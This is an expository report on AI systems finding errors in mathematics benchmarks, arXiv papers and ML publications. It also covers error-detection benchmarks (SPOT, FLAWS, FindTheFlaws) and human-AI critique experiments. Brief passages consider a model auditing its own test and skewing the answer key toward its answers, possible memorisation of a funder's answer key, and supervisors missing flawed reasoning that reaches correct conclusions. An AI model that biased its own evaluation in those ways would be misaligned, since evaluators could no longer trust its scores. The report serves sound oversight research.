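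The early estimate was low because a human review can only count the errors that reviewers notice. If the sampled problems were as faulty as the finished set, about 42% of them contained errors. The second reviewers found errors in about 5%, so they caught roughly one faulty problem in eight. This calculation is rough because Epoch was still adding problems at the time, but it is one of the few available estimates of how much expert reviewers miss in difficult mathematics.

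Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". abvx's commentary, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and correct ideas transferred wrongly into the checking code. It gives no source for these examples, though they fit Epoch's description.

Slips like these do much more damage in an answer key than in a paper. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to colour a large network, and the program that computes the answer leaves out the last case. The mathematics may be sound, and a reader of the written solution might never notice, but the stored answer is wrong, so every correct response is marked wrong. A published theorem is often still true despite a slip of that size. The 42% therefore reflects how hard it is to write an exact answer key, and is a poor guide to how often mathematicians' theorems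 are false.

Most of these also sound like errors that a careful person could have found with enough time. Properly reviewing a FrontierMath problem may mean solving it again from scratch, which could take days. So the audit is good evidence that AI can do hours of patient, expert-level work, and weaker evidence that it can find errors that experts can't.

### What the corrections did to the scores

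All the models scored higher on version 2, and their ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the old version. Fable 5 is a later model, so the corrections explain only part of this gap, and these figures don't show how much.

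If no answer to an affected problem could earn credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4 under the old answer key. The true maximum score was probably higher, because a solver can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem intends.

In October 2025 Epoch pooled all available runs of every model and found that together they had solved 57% of the private Tiers 1–3 problems. It estimated that repeated runs of the same models would level off below 70%. Epoch also picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none. Errors in the answer key very probably explain part of what looked at the time like a limit on the models' ability, because extra attempts don't help when the stored answer is wrong. Researchers who trusted the experts' key were therefore likely to underestimate the models, though the match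 between the two figures of 57% may be a coincidence.

### When a model audits the test it is taking

AI models helped correct a test that measures AI models, which sounds circular. The abvx commentary reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. If a model answers 12 where the answer key lists 14, and the same model then audits the key, it will probably repeat its reasoning, get 12 again, and report an error in the key. That report adds almost nothing to the original disagreement. Someone has to work out independently which number is right, which was the purpose of Epoch's human review.

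Human review doesn't completely remove the circularity, because the model's objections influence which problems people check. When the answer key is wrong and the model is right, the disagreement leads someone to investigate, and the model gains a point. But when the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, nobody investigates because the answers agree, and the model keeps a point it should have lost. The corrections therefore tend to raise scores.

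This bias could be large on a true-or-false test, since any wrong answer to a question with a wrong key would match the key. It should be small in FrontierMath. Epoch designed the problems so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, and a model and an author are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless they made the same mistake.

Long answers also make agreement between models more informative. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch fixed the wording of a public problem in January 2026 after several models answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written but was not the answer its author intended. A single shared assumption could produce agreement on a yes-or-no judgement, such as the ten agents' endorsement of a false OpenSSL vulnerability, but models are very unlikely to agree on twelve digits unless they have done equivalent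 calculations. However, their agreement did not show which question the author had meant to ask.

Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems in the same month, while evaluating the models described in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The first had a faulty grading program, and regrading old answers gave credit to five versions of OpenAI's models. The second had an error in its statement, so Epoch gave a corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Retesting all the stronger models is a sensible safeguard, because otherwise a correction might benefit only the model that prompted it.

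The June rankings show little sign of favouritism. If GPT-5.5 had biased the answer key towards its own answers, OpenAI's models should have gained the most, but the order hardly changed and an Anthropic model came first. This is only mildly reassuring, because models from different companies may make the same mistakes. They do have similar strengths. Epoch sorted its 2025 runs into six groups, and of the 165 problems that any model had solved, 140 had been solved by at least two groups.

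OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see most of the solutions, so one of its models could in principle have learned the faulty answer key and reproduced its errors. The scores give no clear evidence of this. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the rest. On Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

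Epoch AI's later benchmark of Erdős problems asked for proofs in Lean instead of using an answer key. AI translated 18 of the 68 problem statements into Lean, and Epoch warns that errors may remain in them. People no longer have to work out the answers, but they still have to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem.

### A few dozen papers and tens of thousands

Without stored answers like FrontierMath's to compare with, an auditor's flag on a published paper is weak evidence of an error until someone who understands the argument has examined it.

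Castillo-Ramirez did this himself for the papers he checked, which came from research areas that interest him. All five flags were real. The error in his own paper seemed repairable, but some of the other flags were counterexamples to stated theorems.

Five correct flags out of five is limited evidence of an auditor's reliability. An auditor whose flags are right 70% of the time would get the same result about one time in six, and one whose flags are right 55% of the time would get it about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also knew the subject, so he could judge the flags more easily than an outsider could. He presents the exercise as small and asks other mathematicians to send their own counts of papers, flags and real mistakes.

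He argues for this way of working because formalizing every paper would be slow and expensive, and he thinks a certificate of correctness is usually more than people need. He would like journals to run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objection. He also proposes a public record for each paper, showing which reported mistakes people have confirmed and which they have fixed.

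Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, worked at the opposite extreme. His automated system scanned papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. It attempted its own proofs, compared them with those in the papers, and gave verdicts such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". These are the published totals:

| Field | Papers | Errors reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
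| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

That comes to 4,917 reported errors. Rivin says he started with mathematics partly because he is a mathematician and could better validate the output. The system also reported errors in his own papers. But he doesn't say how many flags he checked by hand, so the precision is unknown. At ten minutes per flag, checking all of them would take about 820 hours, while checking a random sample of 100 would take about 17.

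The paper itself contains errors. It gives the number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, but the table's rows add up to 48,996. It also reports a 0% error rate for category theory in two passages and 6.1% elsewhere. These inconsistencies suggest that nobody checked the manuscript very carefully, though they don't mean the flags are wrong.

Rivin claims that the system found errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler, the eighteenth-century mathematician. For four of them, the verdict was "both wrong", meaning that the system's own attempt had failed too. For another, it was only that Euler's argument was incomplete. Some of the papers are modern English translations, so a translator could have introduced a mistake.

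One of the objections to Euler is short enough to check. It concerns a claim about when a sum of powers of $x$ has a finite expression. The system offers the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, for which

$$1 + x + x^3 + x^4 + x^6 + x^7 + \cdots = \frac{1+x}{1-x^3}$$

The formula is right, but the verdict wrongly describes these exponents as having "unbounded gaps". The gap between neighbours is never more than 2. The example may still refute what Euler wrote, but the explanation contains an elementary mistake, and this is one of the few cases Rivin chose to present in detail.

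The differences between fields are also hard to interpret. A high rate in dynamical systems could mean that its papers contain more errors, or that the system makes more mistakes in reading them. Rivin suggests that results in category theory may be structurally easier to analyze automatically.

### Counterexamples to main theorems

In an October 2026 study, MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples, which are easier to check than a general verdict. Tim Gehrunger, one of the five researchers, summarises the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

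| Worst problem reported | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Literal gap: the intention is clear but the wording fails | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error: a simple repair exists | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

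The categories cover very different kinds of failure. A literal gap is a statement that is false as written but would mislead no reader, such as "every finite set of numbers has a largest member", which fails for the empty set. The claim that $x^2 \geq x$ for every positive $x$ is a minor error. It fails at $x = \frac{1}{2}$, but requiring $x \geq 1$ repairs it, as long as the rest of the paper never needs smaller values. A major error leaves no easy way to save the main result.

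The share of older papers with a mistake is 64%, 36% or 6%, depending on whether literal gaps and minor errors count. The curl scans also had a high rate of real problems and a much lower rate of problems that mattered. All three MathArena figures leave out faulty proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample.

The reliability of these figures depends on who verified the counterexamples. Gehrunger writes that each one "was then verified and classified by severity", but doesn't say whether people or an AI model did this. He also describes the 6% as errors that "the model reported". If five mathematicians examined all 476 counterexamples, the study is strong evidence about the literature. If GPT-6.1 Sol verified its own finds, they are closer to unconfirmed reports, though other people can check them quickly. Classifying severity takes more judgement than checking a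 counterexample, because someone has to decide how much of the paper depends on the false statement.

The errors in these papers are also weak examples of mistakes that human experts missed. The authors had approved the papers, but arXiv doesn't send papers to referees, so many of them may have had no other expert reader.

### Why newer papers had fewer errors

The 1.46% rate of major errors in the newer papers represents two papers out of 137. At the older papers' rate of 5.95%, about eight would have had major errors. Given the numbers in both groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 5.2% for the newer papers and roughly 4% to 8% for the older ones, so the two overlap slightly. If the model had flagged major errors in four of the newer papers instead of two, chance could have produced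 so low a count about one time in ten.

Judging by the other rows, a real change is much more likely. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, which is far too large a rise to be chance in groups this big.

Gehrunger's main explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they now do this before posting a draft, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. He also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at finding errors in AI-generated arguments.

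Both explanations depend on authors using AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If the papers acknowledging AI had no counterexamples, and the others had them as often as older papers did, about 48% of papers would still have had a counterexample. MathArena reported 39%. Either many more authors used AI than acknowledged it, which Gehrunger's conversations make believable, or something else changed too. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol may have seen some of the older papers, or later discussions of their mistakes, during training.

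If authors fixed their errors, AI auditing is already improving the literature. But if errors in AI-written arguments are harder for AI auditors to detect, the lower rate means that auditors are missing more of them. AI-written proofs do contain mistakes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within days of its large October release.

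Even if Gehrunger's first explanation is right, the 1.46% could be low while the papers still contain plenty of errors that OpenAI's models tend to miss. Authors who clean up a draft with one of these models remove the errors that such models can find, so MathArena's later audit with GPT-6.1 Sol mostly measures what a second, similar search adds. An auditor that worked differently might find more, as AISLE's did in curl after three other tools had stopped finding anything.

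### What 1,109 computer-checked disproofs mean

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a far larger collection of AI-written Lean versions of mathematics and computer science papers. Lean had checked the mathematics in them. One Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), says that Gemini 4 wrote the translations and that 1,109 of the records are marked as having a disproved key claim.

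News reports give different numbers of papers. 新智元 and Fraga's *DeepMind usa IA para transformar 28 mil artigos científicos em provas matemáticas* (2026) both give about 28,000. DoNews' *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪* (2026) gives about 24,000, but that article is labeled as AI-generated. The lower number may be a slip, since 新智元 counts nearly 240,000 Lean files, and in Chinese notation 240,000 and 24,000 differ only by a decimal point. On either count, 4% to 5% of the papers carry the mark. Most came from arXiv, and more than half date from 2024 or later.

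新智元 reports that the project's repository explicitly states that a mismatch is not the same as an error in the original paper, and that the results do not show that 1,109 papers are wrong. Google DeepMind says on its own page that Lean has checked the formal proofs, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers.

Here is how a correct paper could earn the mark. Its first page announces that $ab = ba$ for all the objects in the paper, and a later theorem states that

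$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$$

The AI translates the theorem and overlooks the announcement on the first page. The formal statement then covers matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Take

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both squares are zero, so the right-hand side is $2ab$, whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the top left corner. The left-hand side is the identity matrix, so the two sides differ. This is a valid disproof, and Lean accepts it, but the paper never made the claim it disproves.

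Borrowed theorems can cause similar trouble. Research papers often rely on major results that nobody has formalized yet, which the project calls megatheorems. DoNews reports that some of the marks arise because a formal proof depends on unverified assumptions of this kind. If the AI states a megatheorem slightly too broadly, the assumption may be false, and Lean can derive anything from a false assumption, including the opposite of a correct theorem. Google DeepMind lists the wording of the megatheorems among the things people still have to verify.

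Bad translations are also especially likely to end up among the disproofs because, as the Xena blog argued, a garbled statement is probably false. If the AI turned just 4% of 28,000 correct theorems into false statements, Lean could confirm about 1,120 disproofs even though none of the papers contained a mistake. But if the papers contained major errors at the rate MathArena reported for older ones, about 1,670 of them would be wrong. Based on the total alone, almost all of the marks could be mistranslations, or almost all could be real errors.

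新智元 found papers in the project's files labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that an AI agent has reviewed the record and nobody has yet contacted the paper's authors. An author who can read a Lean statement, or has help from someone who can, may need only a few minutes to notice that it has dropped an assumption. Writing to authors about 1,109 papers would be a small job compared with formalizing 28,000.

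## Scientific papers: mistakes flagged in print and tests with known errors

A year before Google DeepMind released its disproofs, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 machine learning papers and had people judge a sample of the possible errors it flagged (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). All the papers had appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading conferences, or in the journal TMLR, so they had passed expert review, unlike many of the arXiv papers in the MathArena study.

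### A GPT-5 checker for published papers

The checker works on text extracted from a paper's PDF. One copy of GPT-5 lists the objective mistakes it finds, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof, or a table that contradicts the text. Its instructions rule out comments on novelty, experimental design and writing style. A second copy of GPT-5 rechecks the list and removes apparent false alarms. It also labels a mistake "substantive" if it could change a result, alter how readers interpret the findings, or cause confusion that a typical reader would not notice. A smaller model then sorts the mistakes by type, and GPT-5 suggests corrections. The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

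The checker raised 4.7 flags per paper on average and flagged 2,481 of the 2,500 papers at least once. With 99% of papers flagged, a flag alone doesn't help anyone pick out the bad ones. Other models have the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one model claimed to find "clear errors" in almost every article tested from eight journals. A spot check found that some claims were wrong and others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. The substantive label is more selective, as GPT-5 applied it to at least one mistake in about 27% of the machine learning papers.

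To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues randomly chose 60 papers with at least one substantive flag, divided them among themselves, and judged all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The false alarms typically came from misreading. In one case, the software that extracted the text dropped a square root, so a correct rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ became $1/n$. In another, GPT-5 misunderstood unusual notation that the paper had defined clearly.

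This is much better evidence than a model's own count, though the judges had built the checker and may have been inclined to agree with it. The sample also left out the 73% of papers without a substantive flag, where the precision may differ.

### How serious the confirmed mistakes were

The human judges also decided which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive, and their verdicts can be compared with GPT-5's:

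| | People: substantive | People: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| GPT-5: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

Two-thirds of the confirmed mistakes were minor, even in papers chosen because GPT-5 had flagged something serious in them. One paper, for example, gave 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Of the 86 mistakes that people considered substantive, GPT-5 labelled 24 as minor. In security work, by contrast, Mythos Preview usually erred by rating flaws as too severe.

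Errors classed as "substantive" vary widely in severity. One paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million, which could mislead readers but might not affect the results. A more serious error appeared in a 2020 paper on optimal control, where an invalid step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

Confirming a serious mistake sometimes took mathematical work. A 2021 paper described a neural network that turns a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, into a single summary. It claimed that different graphs always get different summaries if each function in the network gives different outputs for different inputs. GPT-5 flagged one step of the proof because the summary pools the numbers from the nodes without recording which number came from which node.

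GPT-5 had raised the suspicion, and a human judge then found a counterexample to the theorem itself. One graph has two unconnected nodes labelled 0 and 2, and another has two unconnected nodes labelled 1 and 3. If the network computes a new number for each node by swapping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, the first graph's new numbers are 1 and 3, and the second's are 0 and 2. Pooling old and new numbers then gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs, so the theorem is false.

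GPT-5 was less reliable at correcting mistakes. It suggested corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of those corrections (76%) adequate. Overall, 65% of the confirmed mistakes received a correction judged adequate.

To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. If its precision and recall were the same on ordinary papers, about 3.9 of the 4.7 flags per paper would be correct, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

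### Error hunts and AI reviews at conferences

Other people have tried to run such checks across the scientific literature. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort, takes its name from a study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study multiplied a safe limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by a body weight of 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, so an exposure less than a tenth of the limit looked close to it. YesNoError, a commercial project that issued its own cryptocurrency, had similar aims. Arithmetic mistakes suit these projects well because AI can look for them in thousands of papers and anyone with a calculator can confirm them.

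Conferences have instead used AI before publication, when authors can still fix what it finds. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe a system called PAT that divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reports. Google offered it to authors submitting to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML, one on machine learning. PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions, and some of the authors answered a survey:

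| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 124 | 733 |
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| PAT found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |

Authors have little reason to invent errors in their own work, so the last row is fairly strong evidence. One professor reported that PAT had found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm". But authors with something to report may have been more likely to respond. If each response concerned a different submission, and none of the other submissions had a significant theoretical error, the overall rate would still be a little under 6%, or more than 270 papers.

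Nearly half of the STOC authors did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet almost all would use PAT again. This fits the trade-off described for OpenAI's code reviewer, since finding a real error in a proof is worth reading several false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues also note that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full, so probably nobody else would have looked for many of these errors.

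The AI conference AAAI-26 showed AI reviews to its referees as well as its authors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. On a five-point scale, survey respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasized minor issues more.

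Among the referees and senior committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. We can't tell from these opinions what share of the AI's criticisms were correct, because a referee may be impressed by a confident criticism without checking it.

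Users' rejections are also a poor measure of whether an AI's comments are wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website that reviews papers with AI. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690, liking 407 and disliking 283. An AI model sorted the disliked comments by the probable reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. It classed 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial, and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed.

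### SPOT and errors that authors admitted

None of these projects could measure how many natural errors the AI had missed. A test can measure this if it uses papers whose mistakes people have already found. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a collection of such papers, called SPOT, from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could detect it from the paper alone. SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 32 led to a retraction and 59 to a published correction.

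The scores in May 2025 were very low. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.1% recall. In one withdrawn mathematics paper, a gap in the main argument invalidated most of the results. Both models objected only to material in the third section, the one part the gap did not affect.

Repeated runs often found different errors. On a slightly different measure, o3 caught 18.4% of the errors in a single run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. The second figure would have been 18.4% if every run had found the same errors, and 56% if every run had had the same independent chance of catching each error. Chance therefore played a large part in what o3 caught, but some errors were harder for it to catch than others.

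Detection rates also varied widely by kind of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

In the newest results on SPOT errors, Jayaram and colleagues tested AI on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%. The researchers list these figures beside o3's 21.1%, but that score covered all 91 errors, including the duplicated images, and used stricter grading. The fairer comparison is with o3's 62.6% on equations and proofs, though that score took four runs.

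AI systems have probably improved a good deal at this task since 2025, but much less than a rise from 21% to 90% suggests. The 90% figure is also uncertain, since 26 catches out of 29 are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Son and colleagues used papers from 2024 onwards so that models would not have seen them in training, but newer models may have been trained on the retraction notices.

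### How FLAWS plants errors

Errors that authors have admitted are scarce. Son and colleagues began with more than 27,000 promising comments and withdrawal notices and ended with 83 papers. Most known-error tests therefore plant errors in good papers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated the process for 623 papers from ICML 2025, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
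2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds but the text still reads smoothly.
3. New copies of the same model reject edits that are not real errors or that seem too easy to spot.
4. Another copy searches the altered paper, and the researchers discard any error it finds.

GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and 468 of them, about 5%, survived these filters and the final conversion to PDF. The finished test has 713 altered copies with one error each, 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5, so some of the 623 papers appear twice. People checked 118 planted errors and judged 110 to be valid.

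A model taking the test can return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. It succeeds if any of them overlaps with the text that the error affects, even if its explanation is wrong. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors, compared with 21.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 found only 9.0% when just its first passage counted.

The filters explain part of these low scores. GPT-5 wrote 1,358 of the errors that reached the last search. It found more than half of them, and the test leaves those out. The 39.1% therefore mostly measures performance on errors that a strong model had already missed once. GPT-5 and the other four models in the test all did worse on GPT-5's remaining errors than on Gemini's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or models may tend to miss the same errors.

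### Newer tests and their ceilings

Later tests do not remove the errors that models can find, and they report much higher recall:

| Test | Material | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, 2025 | 90 errors in the researchers' own papers | 60% |
| Xi and colleagues, 2025 | 713 errors that passed the filters | 39% |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2026 | 783 errors in papers from AAAI-25 | 64% |
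| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | 24 papers from eight fields | 72% |
| Astrophysics test, 2026 | 177 errors in 15 papers | 71% |
| Machine learning test, 2026 | 180 errors in 15 papers | 81% |

The last two rows come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which planted errors at three levels of severity. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might equate quantities with incompatible units. The study also gave each system an unaltered copy of every paper. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on these copies, as measured by a combination of AI judges and automatic calculations.

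The prompt made a large difference for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when asked only for a referee report, and found 37.3% when given 978 lines of detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 scored about 60% with either prompt. Gemini may have noticed some small errors and left them out of its referee reports, as a human might, so the 11.9% probably understates what it could detect.

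Access to other papers also mattered in astrophysics, where a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of the errors about what those papers contained. No other system caught more than 26.7%. The system had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models' training seemed to have covered the literature already.

A perfect auditor might not score 100% on these tests. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors, and five to be ambiguous. An auditor that flagged only the clear errors in that sample would have scored 82.5%. The combined catches of six models came to 83.3% on the main test, so the models may already be close to the limit of what the test can measure.

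### Sound and flawed solutions in FindTheFlaws

A test containing only flawed papers can't penalise an auditor that objects to everything, as AI code reviewers have tended to do. FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, avoids this by including sound solutions as well as flawed ones. Each item has a question and a worked solution of roughly a page or less. Experts have either approved the solution or marked the location or nature of the error. Some flaws are natural mistakes by AI models. Others come from experts who wrote faulty solutions or from models that researchers asked to introduce an error.

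The test scores two abilities separately. The first is judging whether a solution is sound, measured by an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if every verdict is right. The second is naming the actual flaw. These were the best scores among models from 2024 and 2025, with human experts for comparison where available:

| Material | Verdict, best model | Flaw named, best model | Flaw named, people |
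|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, an invented language | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about code with a correct verdict but faulty reasoning | – | 40% | 26% |

The medical comparison makes the models look better than they should because it used a single clinician. In surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best model.

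On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as several stronger models but was worse at naming the flaws. Saunders and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in older models. GPT-4o's objections would be harder for a person to check, since they would often point to the wrong place.

The last row is the most worrying for oversight. Each item is an argument that reaches the right verdict on whether a program works, but through flawed reasoning. Both models and experts often missed the flaw, apparently because the conclusion was right. A supervisor with this weakness could approve an AI system's reasoning on easy cases, where the answer is known, and be surprised when the same reasoning fails on a hard one.

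### When a test counts a real error as a false alarm

SPOT treats its list of errors as complete, so any flag that doesn't match the list counts as false. Suppose 100 papers each contain one listed error and four smaller ones that nobody has recorded. An auditor finds 60% of both kinds and also raises 60 false alarms:

| | Ordinary auditor | Perfect auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed errors caught | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
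| Unlisted errors caught | 240 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| False alarms | 60 | 0 |
| Total flags | 360 | 500 |
| True precision | 83% | 100% |
| Precision according to the test | 17% | 20% |

The test gives a perfect auditor a precision of only 20%. In general, with $L$ listed errors and $U$ unlisted ones, an auditor that finds everything and makes no mistakes scores

$$\frac{L}{L+U}$$

The recall figure is still correct, since it depends only on the listed errors.

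This effect could in principle explain the gap between o3's 6.1% precision on SPOT and the 83.2% that people found for the GPT-5 checker. o3's scores imply that it raised about 315 flags, nearly four per paper, and that about 19 of them matched the list. If 83% of its flags had been correct, SPOT would have counted about 240 real errors as false alarms.

Son and colleagues looked for unlisted errors by asking specialists to judge the flags on a few of the papers. They found one, a surface area printed in square centimetres instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small. Most of o3's flags were therefore probably wrong. But the specialists examined few papers, and stronger models may find many more unlisted errors. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such errors from false alarms without experts, so they report only recall.

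Studies of published papers can instead overstate a checker's success by counting every small slip it finds. If Bianchi and colleagues had counted only the mistakes that people considered substantive, their checker's precision would have been 27% (86 of 316) instead of 83%. The curl scans had a similar gap.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The studies disagree partly because they used models released at different times. SPOT's original scores come from o3 and other models from that time, the GPT-5 checker used a model released later in 2025, and the best single model on planted errors was GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

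Results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, even for a single model. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives typical examples of planted errors. In one case, the researchers changed a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in one part of a paper and left the correct figure elsewhere. In another, they changed a statement that the training and test data did not overlap to say that the two were the same, but a later section still described them as separate. A reader can find such errors by comparing the two passages, without understanding the research.

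Authors who make a mistake often repeat it throughout the paper. If a bug in their program produces the 2.5, the same number will appear in the abstract, the results and every table, so no passage will contradict another. Finding the error then requires access to the program or a good sense of what speed-up is plausible. Planted errors of the first kind are therefore likely to be easier to find than many natural ones.

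AI-planted errors may also be easier for AI to find, because the kinds of mistakes one model writes may be the kinds another model looks for. Nguyen and colleagues warn that recall could therefore be higher on planted errors than on the errors human experts care about. FLAWS has the opposite bias, because it discards errors that the planting model can find.

The choice of errors can change the result substantially. GPT-5 found 60% of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in their own papers but 39% of those in FLAWS, although both tests used machine learning papers. The methods also differed, since FLAWS limited GPT-5 to ten passages and gave it no second pass. If GPT-5 found only 39% of naturally occurring errors, rather than 60%, the estimate of 6.5 mistakes per published paper would rise to about 10.

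## Experiments in which people judge work with an AI critic

The scores for scientific papers measure AI auditors on their own, but in oversight a person usually reads the auditor's objections and makes the decision. That person may dismiss a correct objection, accept a mistaken one, or read the work less carefully because they expect the AI to have checked it. Most experiments on this used models that are now badly out of date, but several of the results depend mainly on how people behave, which has changed much less.

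### Summaries with hidden flaws

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages a few pages long. Some worked alone, and others could use up to eight criticisms written by a model. The summaries came from the same model, from people summarizing honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Workers who had help from an AI critic listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. When judging the model's own summaries, workers with help found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for those without it. Workers with help also rated those summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

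A longer list could just mean that people accepted bad suggestions. The hidden flaws provide a check on this, because the person who hid each one could say whether a worker had found it. The rise from 27% to 45% that OpenAI announced comes from this test. The people who hid the flaws also judged the other criticisms, and considered 71% of those made with AI help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

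The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, but people wrote more criticisms overall, so the number of mistaken ones also grew. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Given those validity rates, invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

People mostly selected from the model's criticisms, and edited only 15% of the ones they used. The experiment therefore measures how many flaws end up on a list. It doesn't show that people improved at choosing the better of two summaries. The researchers had tried that task first and found it harder to work with.

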